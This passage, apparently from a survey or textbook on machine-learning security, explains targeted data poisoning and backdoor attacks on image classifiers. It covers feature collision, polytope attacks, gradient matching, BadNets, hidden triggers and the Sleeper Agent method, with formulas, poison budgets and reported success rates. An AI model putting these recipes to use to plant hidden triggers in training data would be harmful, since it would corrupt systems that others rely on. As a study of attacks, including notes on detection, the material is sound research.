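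They also tried to extend the attack to neural networks, where the linear equations are impractical because the time to solve them grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Instead, they ran a limited number of training steps and then retraced them backwards, recovering each earlier set of parameters from the later one. This lets the attacker follow the poison's effect back through training without storing every intermediate state. However, 10 poisons in 1,000 images barely raised the error of a network with more than 450,000 parameters, while the same number raised a simple linear classifier's error from 2% to 4.3%. They cautiously suggested that deep networks might resist poisoning better.

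Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, did aim at one input. An influence function estimates how a model's parameters would change if one training example counted slightly more, or looked slightly different, without retraining the model. Let $\theta$ be the trained parameters, $n$ the number of training examples, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. If the attacker changes training image $x$ by a small $\delta$, the loss on the target input changes by roughly

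$$-\frac{1}{n}\; \nabla_\theta L(x_t)^{\top} \, H^{-1} \left[\nabla_x \nabla_\theta L(x)\right] \delta$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The bracket gives the effect of the altered pixels on the image's gradient, which is the direction and strength of that image's pull on the parameters during training. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ converts this effect into a movement of the parameters, which is large in directions where moving them raises the loss on the other examples only slightly. The remaining factor converts that movement into a change in the loss on $x_t$. As Koh and Liang point out, this is mathematically the same attack as the one on support vector machines, except that the loss now comes from one test image.

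In "Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions", Koh and Liang retrained only the last layer of Inception v3, a network already trained on a large set of photographs, to tell dogs from fish using 900 photographs of each. The retrained network classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. They then took each of the 591 in turn as the target and altered training images imperceptibly, without changing the labels. Altering one of the 1,800 training images flipped the prediction for 57% of the targets. Altering two flipped it for 77%, and altering ten flipped it for all but one target.

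The alterations were less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class when measured in pixels, but about as large as that distance when measured in the features that the last layer receives. A tiny change to a photograph can therefore move it a long way in the feature space where the model classifies it, and the next attack used this directly.

### Feature collision

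Shafahi and colleagues dropped the problem of predicting what training will do. Their attacker picks a base image $b$ from the class whose label the target input should receive, and looks for a poison $p$ that resembles the base image in pixels and the target input in features:

$$p = \arg\min_{x} \; \|f(x) - f(x_t)\|^2 + \beta\, \|x - b\|^2$$

In this formula, $f$ is the feature extractor, and $\beta$ sets how closely the poison must resemble the base image. The program alternates between moving the poison's features closer to the target's and moving its pixels back towards the base image.

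Suppose that the target input is a photograph of a fish and the base image is a dog. The poison still looks like a dog, so a careful human checker labels it "dog", and the label is correct. The feature extractor nevertheless places it among the fish, right next to the target. When the victim trains the last layer, the poison starts on the fish side of the boundary with the label "dog", so its loss is high, and training tilts the boundary until the poison lies on the dog side. The target input isn't in the training data and has no term in the loss, so nothing holds it in place. If $w$ is the vector of weights in the last layer, the scores of the poison and the target can differ by at most

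$$\|w\| \cdot \|f(p) - f(x_t)\|$$

Once the poison's score clears the boundary by more than this amount, the target input has to be on the dog side too.

For this to work, the last layer must be able to classify a dog as a fish while still getting the real fish right. It could do so in the experiment because it had 2,048 weights to adjust and only 1,801 training images, including the poison. With more unknowns than equations, some setting of the weights fits every image. Shafahi and colleagues used the same network and the same dog-and-fish task as Koh and Liang, took each of the 1,099 test images as the target in turn, and added one poison each time. All 1,099 attacks succeeded, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong answer. The success rate was still 100% when they limited the change in each pixel to 2 levels out of 255. They warn that attacks on other tasks won't generally succeed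 this often, because this task left so much room to overfit.

The weakness of feature collision is that it requires the feature extractor to stay unchanged. An invisibly altered dog image lands among the fish only because of flaws in the extractor's earlier layers. If the victim retrains those layers as well, training on the correctly labeled poison can correct those flaws. Shafahi and colleagues observed this with a poison frog and a target airplane. After retraining, the poison was back among the frogs, the airplane was still among the airplanes, and the boundary had hardly moved.

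Their remedy was to blend a faint copy of the target into each base image (30% target, 70% base), which gave the poisons something in common with the target that training could not easily remove. They tested this on a small network already trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training. They then retrained all the network's layers on the poisoned data. With 50 poisons made from different base images, roughly 0.1% of the data, the network classified a chosen bird as a dog in about 60% of trials.

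In these successful attacks, the boundary turned by a fraction of a degree, compared with an average of 23 degrees in the dog-and-fish attack. The feature extractor changed instead. It couldn't separate the bird from fifty varied dog images that each contained a trace of it, so it placed the bird's features among those of the dogs.

### Surrounding the target input

Feature collision also works less well when the attacker doesn't know the victim's feature extractor. The attacker can craft a poison that collides with the target input in a surrogate model, but a different network will place the two images apart in its feature space. Making them collide in many surrogates at once makes the changes to the poison easier to see. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) shows a photograph of a hook in which most of a fish became visible this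 way.

Their Convex Polytope attack uses several poisons and lets each lie some distance from the target, provided that together they surround it. The features of the target should be a weighted average of the features of the $k$ poisons:

$$f(x_t) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j\, f(p_j), \qquad c_j \geq 0, \quad \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j = 1$$

The points that satisfy this condition form a polytope whose corners are the poisons. A linear classifier's score for a weighted average of points is the same weighted average of their scores. Suppose two poisons have features $(-2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$ and the target has $(0, 0)$, halfway between them. If a classifier gives the poisons scores of 0.4 and 1.2 for "hook", it must give the target 0.8. Zhu and colleagues prove that if the target lies outside the polytope, some linear classifier labels all the poisons as the attacker wants and still gets the target right.

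The attacker searches for poisons that nearly meet the condition in many surrogates at once, with different weights $c_j$ for each surrogate. In their main experiment, Zhu and colleagues tried to make networks classify particular frog images as ships. They used 18 surrogates to craft five poisoned ship images for each of 50 target frogs. The victim then trained its last layer on 500 images that included the five poisons, a budget of 1%. The attack succeeded about half the time or more against most networks, including some with designs that none of the surrogates had, while the success rate of feature collision never reached 50%.

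When the victim retrained every layer, poisons that surrounded the target only in the final features almost always failed. Zhu and colleagues then required the poisons to surround the target at several depths of the network. The success rate rose above 60% on designs included among the surrogates, but GoogLeNet, which was not included, remained hard to fool.

Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, found a flaw in this method. As soon as the target input crosses into the polytope, the search has no reason to continue, so the target usually ends up just inside the edge. A slightly different feature extractor can leave it outside. Their solution is to fix every weight at $1/k$, which puts the target at the centre:

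$$f(x_t) \approx \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} f(p_j)$$

This also removes the search for the weights, which was the slowest part of the computation. Making five poisons with the older method took around 17 hours on a graphics processor, and the new method was about twelve times as fast when the victim retrained the whole network. Average success in that setting rose by 26.75%.

(Zhu and colleagues describe feature collision as the special case of their attack in which all weights are equal. That isn't right. Equal weights require only the average of the poisons to match the target, whereas feature collision requires each poison to match it. In the example with hooks, the average is exactly on the target, although neither poison is near it.)

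### Simulating the victim's training

All these attacks need a feature extractor that exists before the poisoning and changes little afterwards. A victim who trains from scratch begins with random parameters, so there are no features to collide with. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) returned to the original optimisation problem for this case, but simulated only a very short stretch of training.

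Starting from a surrogate's current parameters $\theta_0$, the attacker takes two ordinary training steps on the clean and poisoned data together, then checks the loss on the target input and adjusts the poisons $X_p$ to reduce it:

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_0), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_1)$$

$$X_p \leftarrow X_p - \beta\, \nabla_{X_p} L\left(x_t, a;\, \theta_2\right)$$

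Huang and colleagues simulated only two training steps, although a full run takes tens of thousands and Muñoz-González and colleagues had followed between 60 and 200. The attacker can't know the victim's random starting parameters or the order in which the training program will draw the examples, so an accurate simulation of one long run yields poisons that work only for that run. Huang and colleagues instead kept 24 surrogates at different stages of training, averaged the loss on the target across all of them, and restarted each surrogate from new random parameters when it reached the end. The poisons therefore had to push the parameters in a useful direction at any stage of training.

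Tests of this attack used CIFAR-10, with ten target images for each pair of classes and six newly trained victim networks for each target. With 500 poisons, or 1% of the training set, the targets received the attacker's label in 40–90% of cases, depending on the network and the classes. Success fell sharply when the budget was cut from 1% to 0.1%. Feature collision failed every time under the same conditions. When the victim fine-tuned a pre-trained network on the poisoned data, about 25 poisons (0.05%) were enough for the attack to succeed every time.

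Huang and colleagues also uploaded poisoned data to Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trained image classifiers without revealing its methods. With 0.5% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded in more than 15% of cases. That rate is low for an attacker who needs a particular image to fail, but the researchers crafted the poisons on a surrogate network, knowing nothing about the one the service used.

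MetaPoison's poisons did not collide with the target in feature space and were often far from it. Huang and colleagues could see that training moved the target towards the poisons' class, but they could not tell which property of the poisons caused this. The method is also more flexible than feature collision, which can only give the target the label that the poisons carry. In one variant, Huang and colleagues altered photographs of birds so that the network failed to recognise another bird, much as someone might submit doctored portraits of themselves to a face-recognition system to avoid later identification. This worked in every trial with birds, but the poisons made up 10% of the data.

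### Matching gradients

MetaPoison is expensive. Geiping and colleagues put its cost on CIFAR-10 at the equivalent of about 8,900 passes through the training data. Their own attack, *Witches' Brew*, starts from the crude attack that a clean-label attacker can't use. If the training set contained the target input with the wrong label $a$, that example would have a gradient, and following it would teach the network the mistake. The attacker can't insert the example, but can look for correctly labelled images that have the same effect on the parameters. Ideally, the $P$ poisons would satisfy

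$$\nabla_\theta L(x_t, a) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{P} \sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta L(x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i)$$

at every point during training. The lengths of the gradients vary too much for this to be feasible, so Geiping and colleagues match only the direction. Write $g_t$ for the left-hand side and $g_p$ for the right. The attacker minimises

$$1 - \frac{g_t \cdot g_p}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}$$

which is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular.

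Suppose the victim takes a small gradient descent step of size $\alpha$ using a gradient $g$. The loss on the target, measured against the attacker's label, changes by about $-\alpha\, (g_t \cdot g)$, where $g_t$ is the gradient of that loss. As long as the angle between $g$ and $g_t$ is less than 90 degrees, fitting the training data also makes the wrong answer more likely. Because $g$ comes from all the data in the step, including clean images, Geiping and colleagues checked whether the poisons could influence its direction enough. They found that the angle stayed below 90 degrees throughout training on poisoned data, but rose above 90 degrees without the poisons.

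The attacker computes the match using the parameters of a single network trained on clean data and relies on it holding for other parameters, which isn't guaranteed. Most victims randomly shift, crop and mirror their images during training, which can spoil the match. Poisons that succeeded every time without these changes succeeded only 32.5% of the time with them. When the attacker applied similar random changes while making the poisons, the success rate rose to 91.25%.

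In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Geiping and colleagues drew ten random pairs of target and poison class and trained eight new victims on each poisoned dataset. With a budget of 1% and pixel changes of up to 16 levels out of 255, the attack succeeded 90% of the time against an 18-layer network trained from scratch. In the same setting, the feature-collision objective managed 1.25% and the Bullseye Polytope objective 3.75%. (A later section covers tests that put all these attacks under common conditions.)

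The method needs gradients only for the poisons, not for the rest of the data, so it also works on much larger datasets. ImageNet, a standard collection for training image classifiers, has more than a million photographs. The attack altered 0.05% of them by at most 8 levels per pixel and fooled newly trained networks 80% of the time. Making the poisons took less than four hours on a graphics processor, whereas MetaPoison would have needed more than 500 days. Google's AutoML was again harder to fool. It gave the attacker's label as its first answer in one run out of five, though the label was in its top five every time.

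### Attacks since 2024

*SAGE* (2026), a method for cleaning poisoned training data, still uses feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching as its three representative attacks. Recent work has mostly refined these attacks or examined when they succeed.

The attacks above target one image file, but a camera captures an object from changing angles and distances. *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (2024) extends gradient matching to these varying views and argues that the method should match the gradient's length as well as its direction. Suppose the target's gradient has length 10 and the poisons' gradient lies at an angle to it whose cosine is 0.5. At that angle, the poison gradient closest to the target's has length $0.5 \times 10 = 5$. A poison gradient of length 1 would get the same score for direction but move the parameters only a fifth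 as far in each step. *Witches' Brew* left length out because it varies so much during training, although Geiping and colleagues found that matching both worked better on small, narrow networks.

An attacker can also improve the poisons by generating new images instead of relying on existing photographs. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024) does this with a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture in many small steps, which the attacker can steer. The method works for both targeted poisoning and backdoors.

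*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) studies a dirty-label attack in which the attacker can flip training labels but can't change or add examples. The target is not in the training data, so the attacker has to choose other examples whose flipped labels will move the decision boundary to the other side of the target. The attacker knows that the classifier is linear, but not which loss or training procedure the victim uses.

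*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) questions the average success rates that most papers report, because some inputs are much easier targets than others and an average over random targets hides the difference. Earlier results had suggested this. When Shafahi and colleagues chose airplanes that the network already classified with low confidence, success rose from 53% to 70%. The 2025 paper shows how to estimate an input's vulnerability from a model trained on clean data, without knowing which attack to expect. A defender could use this to find the inputs that need the most protection. It is less useful to an attacker who needs a specific input to fail and can't choose an easier one.

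### Why the effect stays local

None of the targeted objectives above has a term for protecting other inputs. MetaPoison and *Witches' Brew* minimise the loss on the target alone, yet Huang and colleagues saw a noticeable effect on overall accuracy only when the poisons reached 10% of the data. The victim's own training protects the other inputs, because clean examples still make up most of the training loss and misclassifying many of them would raise it.

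For a victim who trains only the last layer, Koh and Liang's formulas show more exactly how far the damage spreads. Take a classifier with two classes that turns its score into a probability (logistic regression), and add one poison with features $f(p)$. Let $r$ be the probability that the classifier gave the wrong label for the poison before training on it. The score of any other input $x$ then shifts towards the poison's label by about

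$$\frac{r}{n}\; f(x)^{\top} H^{-1} f(p)$$

Suppose there are two features, and ordinary images vary a lot in the first but very little in the second, so that $H$ has 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its inverse has 1 and 100 on the diagonal. If the poison and the target both have features $(1, 1)$, the product for the target is $1 + 100 = 101$. For an ordinary image with features $(1, 0)$, it is 1. The poison therefore moves the target's score about a hundred times as far as the ordinary image's, because the target shares the poison's unusual feature and the clean data barely constrain that feature's weight.

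This probably explains why one poison in the dog-and-fish experiment turned the boundary by 23 degrees but lowered accuracy by only 0.2%. The experiment had fewer training images than its 2,048 features, so the boundary could turn a long way in directions in which ordinary photographs barely vary. Koh and Liang noticed that their own attack pushed training images in such a direction. The corner pixel in the earlier toy backdoor exploits the same kind of freedom, but the attacker can add that pixel to any input, whereas the target of a targeted attack must already have the unusual feature.

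The formula is only an approximation for small changes, and it doesn't cover networks in which every layer is retrained. But it suggests that "local" means close to the target in features, which can include other photographs of the same thing. Koh and Liang took 30 pictures of one dog in different poses and places and altered a single training image to raise the average loss on all of them. The classifier then misclassified 16 of the 30. Aghakhani and colleagues built poisons from several photographs of an object and tested them on photographs they had not used. The attack succeeded on 49.56% of these, an improvement of more than 16% over poisons built from a single photograph, without using more poisons.

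## How a backdoor makes every triggered input fail

Because a backdoor attacker supplies the unusual feature as a trigger, the simplest version of the attack needs no surrogate model.

### The BadNets recipe

Before turning to road signs, Gu and colleagues worked out their method on MNIST's handwritten digits, where their honest network was 99.5% accurate. The attack has four steps:

1. Pick a random share of the training images and copy them.
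2. Stamp the trigger on each copy. On the digits, this was either one bright pixel in the bottom right corner or a small pattern of bright pixels there.
3. Give each copy the attacker's label.
4. Add the copies to the training set and train the network.

The original images stay in the training set with their correct labels, so the same handwritten 1 may appear twice, once with a dark corner and the label "1", and once with a bright pixel in that corner and the label "5". The network can fit both examples only by using the corner to tell them apart.

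Gu and colleagues ran the single-pixel attack on all 90 pairs of a true digit and a wrong label. For every pair, at most 0.09% of the triggered test images failed to get the attacker's label. Error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above the honest network's, and for some pairs slightly below. In some runs they had to change the training settings before the network would fit the poisoned data, which a dishonest contractor can do but someone who only supplies data can't.

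A harder version of the attack made the network add one to any triggered digit, so it labelled a triggered 3 as a 4. The trigger alone doesn't determine the label, so the network also has to recognise the digit. Error on triggered images was still only 0.56%, and clean error was 0.48%, against 0.50% for a network trained without the backdoor. An attacker free to choose the design could build this from three networks: a normal classifier, a second one with shifted labels, and a detector that chooses between them. The victim has fixed the design in advance, so the attacker can't add networks, but a single ordinary network could do all three jobs.

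Gu and colleagues controlled the whole training run, so they had little reason to limit the number of poisoned examples. They reported success when these made up 10% of the training set. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* and found that 75 poisoned images out of 50,000 (0.15%) were enough. The method has hardly changed since. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) stamps a 3×3-pixel white square on 5–20% of the training images and relabels them all as one class.

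### Inside the road-sign network

For the road signs, Gu and colleagues tried a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower as triggers, besides the yellow square. All three worked: the networks classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The software that pasted the triggers scaled them to the sign but ignored its angle, so the poisons looked slightly artificial. To see whether the backdoor would respond to a real object, the researchers stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network answered "speed limit" with 95% confidence. (This was one photograph, so it demonstrates that the attack can work on a street, not how often.)

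Gu and colleagues also looked for the parts of the network that detect the trigger. In the digit networks, some of the first layer's filters, which are small pattern detectors applied across the image, responded specifically to the trigger. The road-sign networks had no such filters in the first layer. Gu and colleagues suggest that this is because signs, and hence triggers, appear at many sizes and angles, so detecting them takes several layers. But at the end of the feature extractor, they found three groups of neurons that were active when the trigger was present and inactive otherwise. These neurons in effect act as the extra feature $u$ from the earlier toy example, which was always 0 in clean data.

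The backdoor survived retraining on Swedish signs because the victim replaced only the final layers and kept the feature extractor, including the trigger neurons.

| Network retrained on Swedish signs | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on triggered signs |
|---|---|---|
| From an honest American network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| From a backdoored American network | 74.9% | 61.6% |

The trigger lowered the backdoored network's accuracy by 13.3 points. It also lowered the accuracy of a network without the backdoor by 2.5 points, because it covered part of the sign, so the backdoor accounts for roughly 11 points of the drop. This result is weaker than the one on American signs, because the attacker can only cause more mistakes and no longer chooses the wrong label. The new layers were trained without poisoned examples, so they never learned to link the trigger to a particular label. The mistakes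 probably occur because the trigger neurons were almost inactive on clean Swedish signs, so training barely adjusted the new weights attached to them, and those weights stayed close to their random starting values. When a trigger appears, the neurons add noise to the classification through these weights.

Gu and colleagues strengthened the backdoor's effect by multiplying the weights leading into the trigger neurons by 20 before handing over the American network. Accuracy on triggered Swedish signs fell to 45.1%, and clean accuracy fell to 68.3%. The 25% loss of accuracy in the paper's abstract comes from this strengthened network. Changing the weights by hand is model poisoning, so an attacker who could only add training examples would have been limited to the smaller effect of the unstrengthened network.

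### Why the effect reaches new images

The attacker needs the network to learn "bright corner means 5", and to ignore everything else about the poisons. Ordinary training tends to do this, and a look at the last layer shows why. Suppose the feature extractor has a feature $u$ that is 1 on triggered images and 0 on all others. Let $q_i$ be the probability that the network currently gives to the attacker's label on the $i$-th poison. With the logarithmic loss, one step of gradient descent changes the weight from $u$ to the attacker's label by

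$$\Delta w = \eta \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{poisons}} (1 - q_i)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Clean images drop out of the sum because $u = 0$ for them. Every remaining term is positive, so all the poisons push the weight the same way, and they keep pushing until the network gives them the attacker's label.

The trigger is the only feature that always appears with the attacker's label, so training gives it most of the weight. If the attacker adds the trigger to a hundred random digits and labels them all "5", about ten of them will be 9s, and training on these strengthens the association between the loop of a 9 and the label "5". But training on thousands of clean 9s weakens that association. Once the trigger's weight is large enough, the network outputs "5" for any digit with the trigger, including digits that weren't in the training set.

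*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of how models come to rely on misleading cues, treats the link between a trigger and its label as a spurious correlation. The link exists only because the attacker distorted the training data.

Gu and colleagues checked that the bottom right corner was dark in every clean image, to rule out clean digits that set off the backdoor by accident. The check also guarantees that no clean image pairs the trigger with a different label. Suppose the training set held 600 poisons labelled "5" and 600 clean digits with a bright corner, spread evenly over the ten labels. Only 660 of the 1,200 images with a bright corner, or 55%, would then be labelled "5". The network would have to rely less on the trigger or misclassify clean digits that the victim might well have in the test set.

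The poisons also need to differ from one another. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, warn that a poison built from one image, with the trigger in one place, may fool the model only on that image with the trigger in that place. Such an attack would be closer to targeted poisoning than to a backdoor. With a single image, the trigger and the background always occur together, so the training data doesn't show which of them explains the label.

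None of this requires the trigger to be artificial. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, pasted hats onto photographs of cats and left the label "cat" unchanged. The trained model then leaned towards "cat" whenever someone in another photograph acquired a hat. They also found that adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball" even if nobody has touched the training data. They regard a trigger as simply another feature, and measure how strong a feature is by how much one more example of it matters. If $g(k)$ is the model's average performance on images with the feature after training on exactly $k$ such images, the feature's strength is

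$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

A few dozen poisoned examples can have a large effect because a good trigger is like a rare dog breed in the training data. One more photograph of a rare breed helps the model a lot with that breed, while one more photograph containing a common feature such as grass changes almost nothing.

### Room for a second rule

A feature that predicts the attacker's label is no use if the model can't represent the extra rule. Manoj and Blum turn this into an exact condition. Let $h^*$ be the classifier that labels everything correctly, and $\mathcal{H}$ the set of classifiers that the learner can choose from. The memorisation capacity is the largest $k$ for which there are $k$ separate sets of inputs $X_1, \dots, X_k$ such that, for every way of assigning labels $b_1, \dots, b_k$ to them, some $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

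$$h(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[h(x) = h^*(x)\right] = 1$$

In words, the learner can attach arbitrary labels to $k$ irrelevant groups of inputs without misclassifying ordinary ones. For a backdoor, each group consists of the inputs that carry a particular permitted trigger. Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor attack can succeed if the capacity for such groups is at least 1, and that no attack can succeed if it is 0. A capacity of $k$ lets the attacker plant $k$ backdoors at once, each with its own trigger and label.

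Three of their examples show what the capacity depends on:

- A linear classifier has $d$ features, but ordinary inputs vary in only $s$ dimensions. The capacity is at least $d - s$. The toy classifier with the corner pixel had $d = 2$ and $s = 1$, so it had room for one backdoor.
- Ordinary inputs fill a solid convex region, and the learner considers only linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin. The capacity is 0, because any boundary other than the correct one would mislabel some ordinary inputs.
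- Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely. The correct label changes $s$ times along the line, but the learner's classifiers may change up to $d$ times. The capacity is at least $(d-s)/2$, rounded down, because it takes two changes to give a single point the opposite label and return.

The last example matters because there the data leave no part of the input space empty. Spare flexibility in the classifier is enough.

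Large networks can fit even random labels, so they almost certainly have capacity to spare. Whether ordinary training finds the backdoored function is a different matter, and the theory settles it only for an idealised learner that always finds the classifier with the fewest training errors. Its estimate of the poison budget is also very cautious. For linear classifiers, the number of poisons that suffices is proportional to

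$$\frac{(d + 1) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon'}$$

where $\delta$ is the chance that the attack fails and $\varepsilon'$ the share of triggered inputs that the attacker is willing to lose. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. With $\varepsilon' = 0.01$, the formula gives about 300,000, six times as many poisons as CIFAR-10 has training images (leaving aside the unknown constant of proportionality).

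### One poison can suffice

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that, in some settings, a single poisoned training example is enough to create a backdoor. Earlier proofs of this kind assumed that the attacker knew all the training data or its exact distribution, but this one doesn't require the attacker to know any individual training example.

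Take a linear classifier with weights $w$, which labels $x$ positive if $w \cdot x \geq 0$. The victim minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C \sum_{i} \max\left(0,\; 1 - y_i\, w \cdot x_i\right)$$

where the first term keeps the weights small and $C$ sets how much the training errors count. The attacker picks a direction $u$ of length 1 and adds the single poison $x_p = r u$, labelled positive. The trigger adds a multiple of the same poison to an input:

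$$T(x) = x + \alpha x_p$$

The easiest case is a direction that clean data don't use at all, such as a pixel that is always black. Let $v$ be the classifier's weight along $u$. Only the penalty and the poison depend on it, so training chooses the $v$ that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}v^2 + C \max(0,\; 1 - r v)$$

Below $v = 1/r$, raising $v$ a little increases the penalty at rate $v$ and reduces the poison's loss at rate $Cr$. If $r > 1/\sqrt{C}$, the reduction is larger all the way up, so training stops exactly at $v = 1/r$ and the poison gets a score of 1. The score of a triggered input is then

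$$w \cdot T(x) = w \cdot x + \alpha$$

If scores on clean inputs lie between $-B$ and $B$, setting $\alpha = B$ makes every triggered input positive. Clean inputs have no component along $u$, so the poison does not change their scores.

An attacker who doesn't know of an unused direction can draw one at random. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given input, so each clean example interferes with the poison only slightly. But there are $n$ of them. If $R$ is the length of the longest clean input and $\tau$ an upper limit on the cosine of the angle between the poison and any clean example, then the poison must have length

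$$r > \tfrac{1}{2}\left(n\tau R + \sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2 + 4/C}\right)$$

With $\tau = 0$, this reduces to the earlier condition. With 1,000 examples, $\tau = 0.1$ and $R = C = 1$, the poison must be about 100 times as long as the longest clean input. To compute this length, the attacker must know $R$, $n$, $B$, the model's design and the training method, including $C$.

The extension to neural networks covers ReLU networks, in which each layer replaces negative numbers with zero. If such a network $f$ has no constant terms, doubling the input doubles the output, and so

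$$f(x + \alpha x_p) = \alpha\, f\left(x_p + \tfrac{x}{\alpha}\right)$$

When $\alpha$ is large, the input on the right is almost the same as the poison, which the network has learned to score as positive. The proof that the network learns this requires very wide layers whose weights change little during training. The attacker also has to know how fast the network's output can change near the poison.

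Peinemann and colleagues tested the attack on five two-class tasks, including separating spam from other mail and vehicles from animals in CIFAR-10. Every triggered test input received the attacker's label, and accuracy on clean inputs fell modestly at most. The poisons could be much shorter than the theory requires. For CIFAR-10, the poison was no longer than the longest clean image, but the trigger was about four times as long. Adding it to an image would probably produce something that couldn't be stored as an ordinary picture and would hide the original content. Peinemann and colleagues leave aside whether a simple filter would catch the poison. The theorem shows that the poison budget doesn't have to grow with the dataset, but it doesn't describe an attack with a trigger as small as a sticker on a stop sign.

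One poison is enough in Peinemann and colleagues' attack because it contains only the trigger. A stamped photograph contains both a trigger and a picture, so the trigger must appear on varied photographs for training to separate the two.

### Correct labels

A defender can find some dirty-label poisons, like those of BadNets, without looking at every image. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, by loss. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisons. The 2025 survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* lists dirty-label poisons as often the easiest to detect.

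Turner and colleagues found that the obvious remedy, stamping the trigger only on images that already belong to the attacker's class, hardly works. If the attacker wanted every triggered image classified as a "bird", this would mean stamping photographs of birds and leaving their labels alone. Even when Turner and colleagues stamped a quarter of the images in the attacker's class, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes.

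The sum over $(1 - q_i)$ explains the failure. If the network already gives an image of a bird a probability of 0.99 for "bird", it has almost nothing left to learn from that image, so the image adds only 0.01 to the sum that moves the trigger's weight. A poison with a probability of 0.1 for "bird" adds 0.9. Wrong labels made the poisons hard to classify. Without them, the attacker has to find another way to make the poisons hard to classify.

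Turner and colleagues found two methods. The first used a generative network, which produces images from lists of numbers, to blend each poison slightly towards another class. The second used a technique from evasion attacks. They computed a small change to the image that made an independently trained classifier get it wrong, and then added the trigger. In both cases, a person would still accept the label. The second method worked better. With 75 poisons, its success rate was above 50% for half of the classes.

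Turner and colleagues explain the difference by the evidence the trigger has to outweigh. Blended images tend to be blurry, so a network can learn to use the trigger only when the image shows little else. In an attack, the trigger appears on a sharp photograph of, say, a truck, and has to outweigh all the evidence for "truck". The evasion-style changes put features of a wrong class into the poisons, so the network has to learn to follow the trigger despite those features. Results with random noise fitted this explanation, since a little noise strengthened the attack and a lot weakened it. During training, Turner and colleagues also measured the network's loss on the poisons with the trigger removed. The loss stayed high because the network had learned to recognize the trigger rather than the birds in the images.

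The trigger was still a conspicuous black-and-white pattern in a corner. They made it fainter by shifting each pixel only 16 levels out of 255, and repeated it in all four corners so that random cropping and mirroring wouldn't remove it. This version needed about 300 poisons. However, the attacker doesn't have to hide the trigger at test time. Wherever the faint trigger worked on more than 20% of test images, the full-strength pattern worked on nearly all of them.

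### Triggers that never appear in the training data

Saha and colleagues went further and kept the trigger out of the training data altogether. Their method applies feature collision to triggered images. Let $b$ be a base image from the attacker's class and $x$ an image from the source class, which is the class that the attacker wants the model to misclassify. With $f$ as the feature extractor, the poison is

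$$p = \arg\min_{z} \; \|f(z) - f(T(x))\|^2 \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \|z - b\|_\infty \leq \epsilon$$

The constraint limits the change in each pixel to $\epsilon$, usually 16 levels. When the victim trains the last layer on such a poison, the decision boundary shifts as in the original attack, but this time the shift places the triggered source images in the target class.

Poisons that all collided with one triggered image would produce only a targeted attack on that image. To get a backdoor, Saha and colleagues kept drawing new source images and trigger positions during optimisation. At each step they paired each poison with a different nearby triggered image, so that the poisons spread over the whole cluster of triggered images.

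"Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks" tested poisons that hide the trigger on pairs of ImageNet classes, with 800 clean training images per class and 100 poisons. The trigger covered less than 2% of the picture. Accuracy on source images with the trigger dropped from 98.7% to 43.7%, while accuracy on clean images was 98.2%. Mislabelled poisons with a visible trigger reduced accuracy on triggered images to 42.4%, so hiding the trigger weakened the attack very little.

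That holds only when conditions favor the attacker. The victim was fine-tuning a network that the attacker knew, and the attack weakened as the victim retrained more layers. The attack also didn't control every triggered input. In a test with 20 classes, it succeeded on 69.3% of triggered images from one chosen source class, but on only 30.7% when the source could be any class. Triggered images from many classes are too scattered in feature space for a small set of poisons to cover.

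### Sleeper Agent

To reach victims who train from scratch, Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, adapted gradient matching to hidden triggers. They replaced the gradient for the single target with an average over $K$ triggered images from the source class:

$$g_t = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_\theta L\left(T(x_k), a\right)$$

The attacker then crafts correctly labelled poisons so that their gradient matches the direction of $g_t$, as in *Witches' Brew*. Matching gradients for several unrelated targets at once had often failed, but triggered images of one class share the class and the trigger, so their gradients probably have a large common part that remains after averaging.

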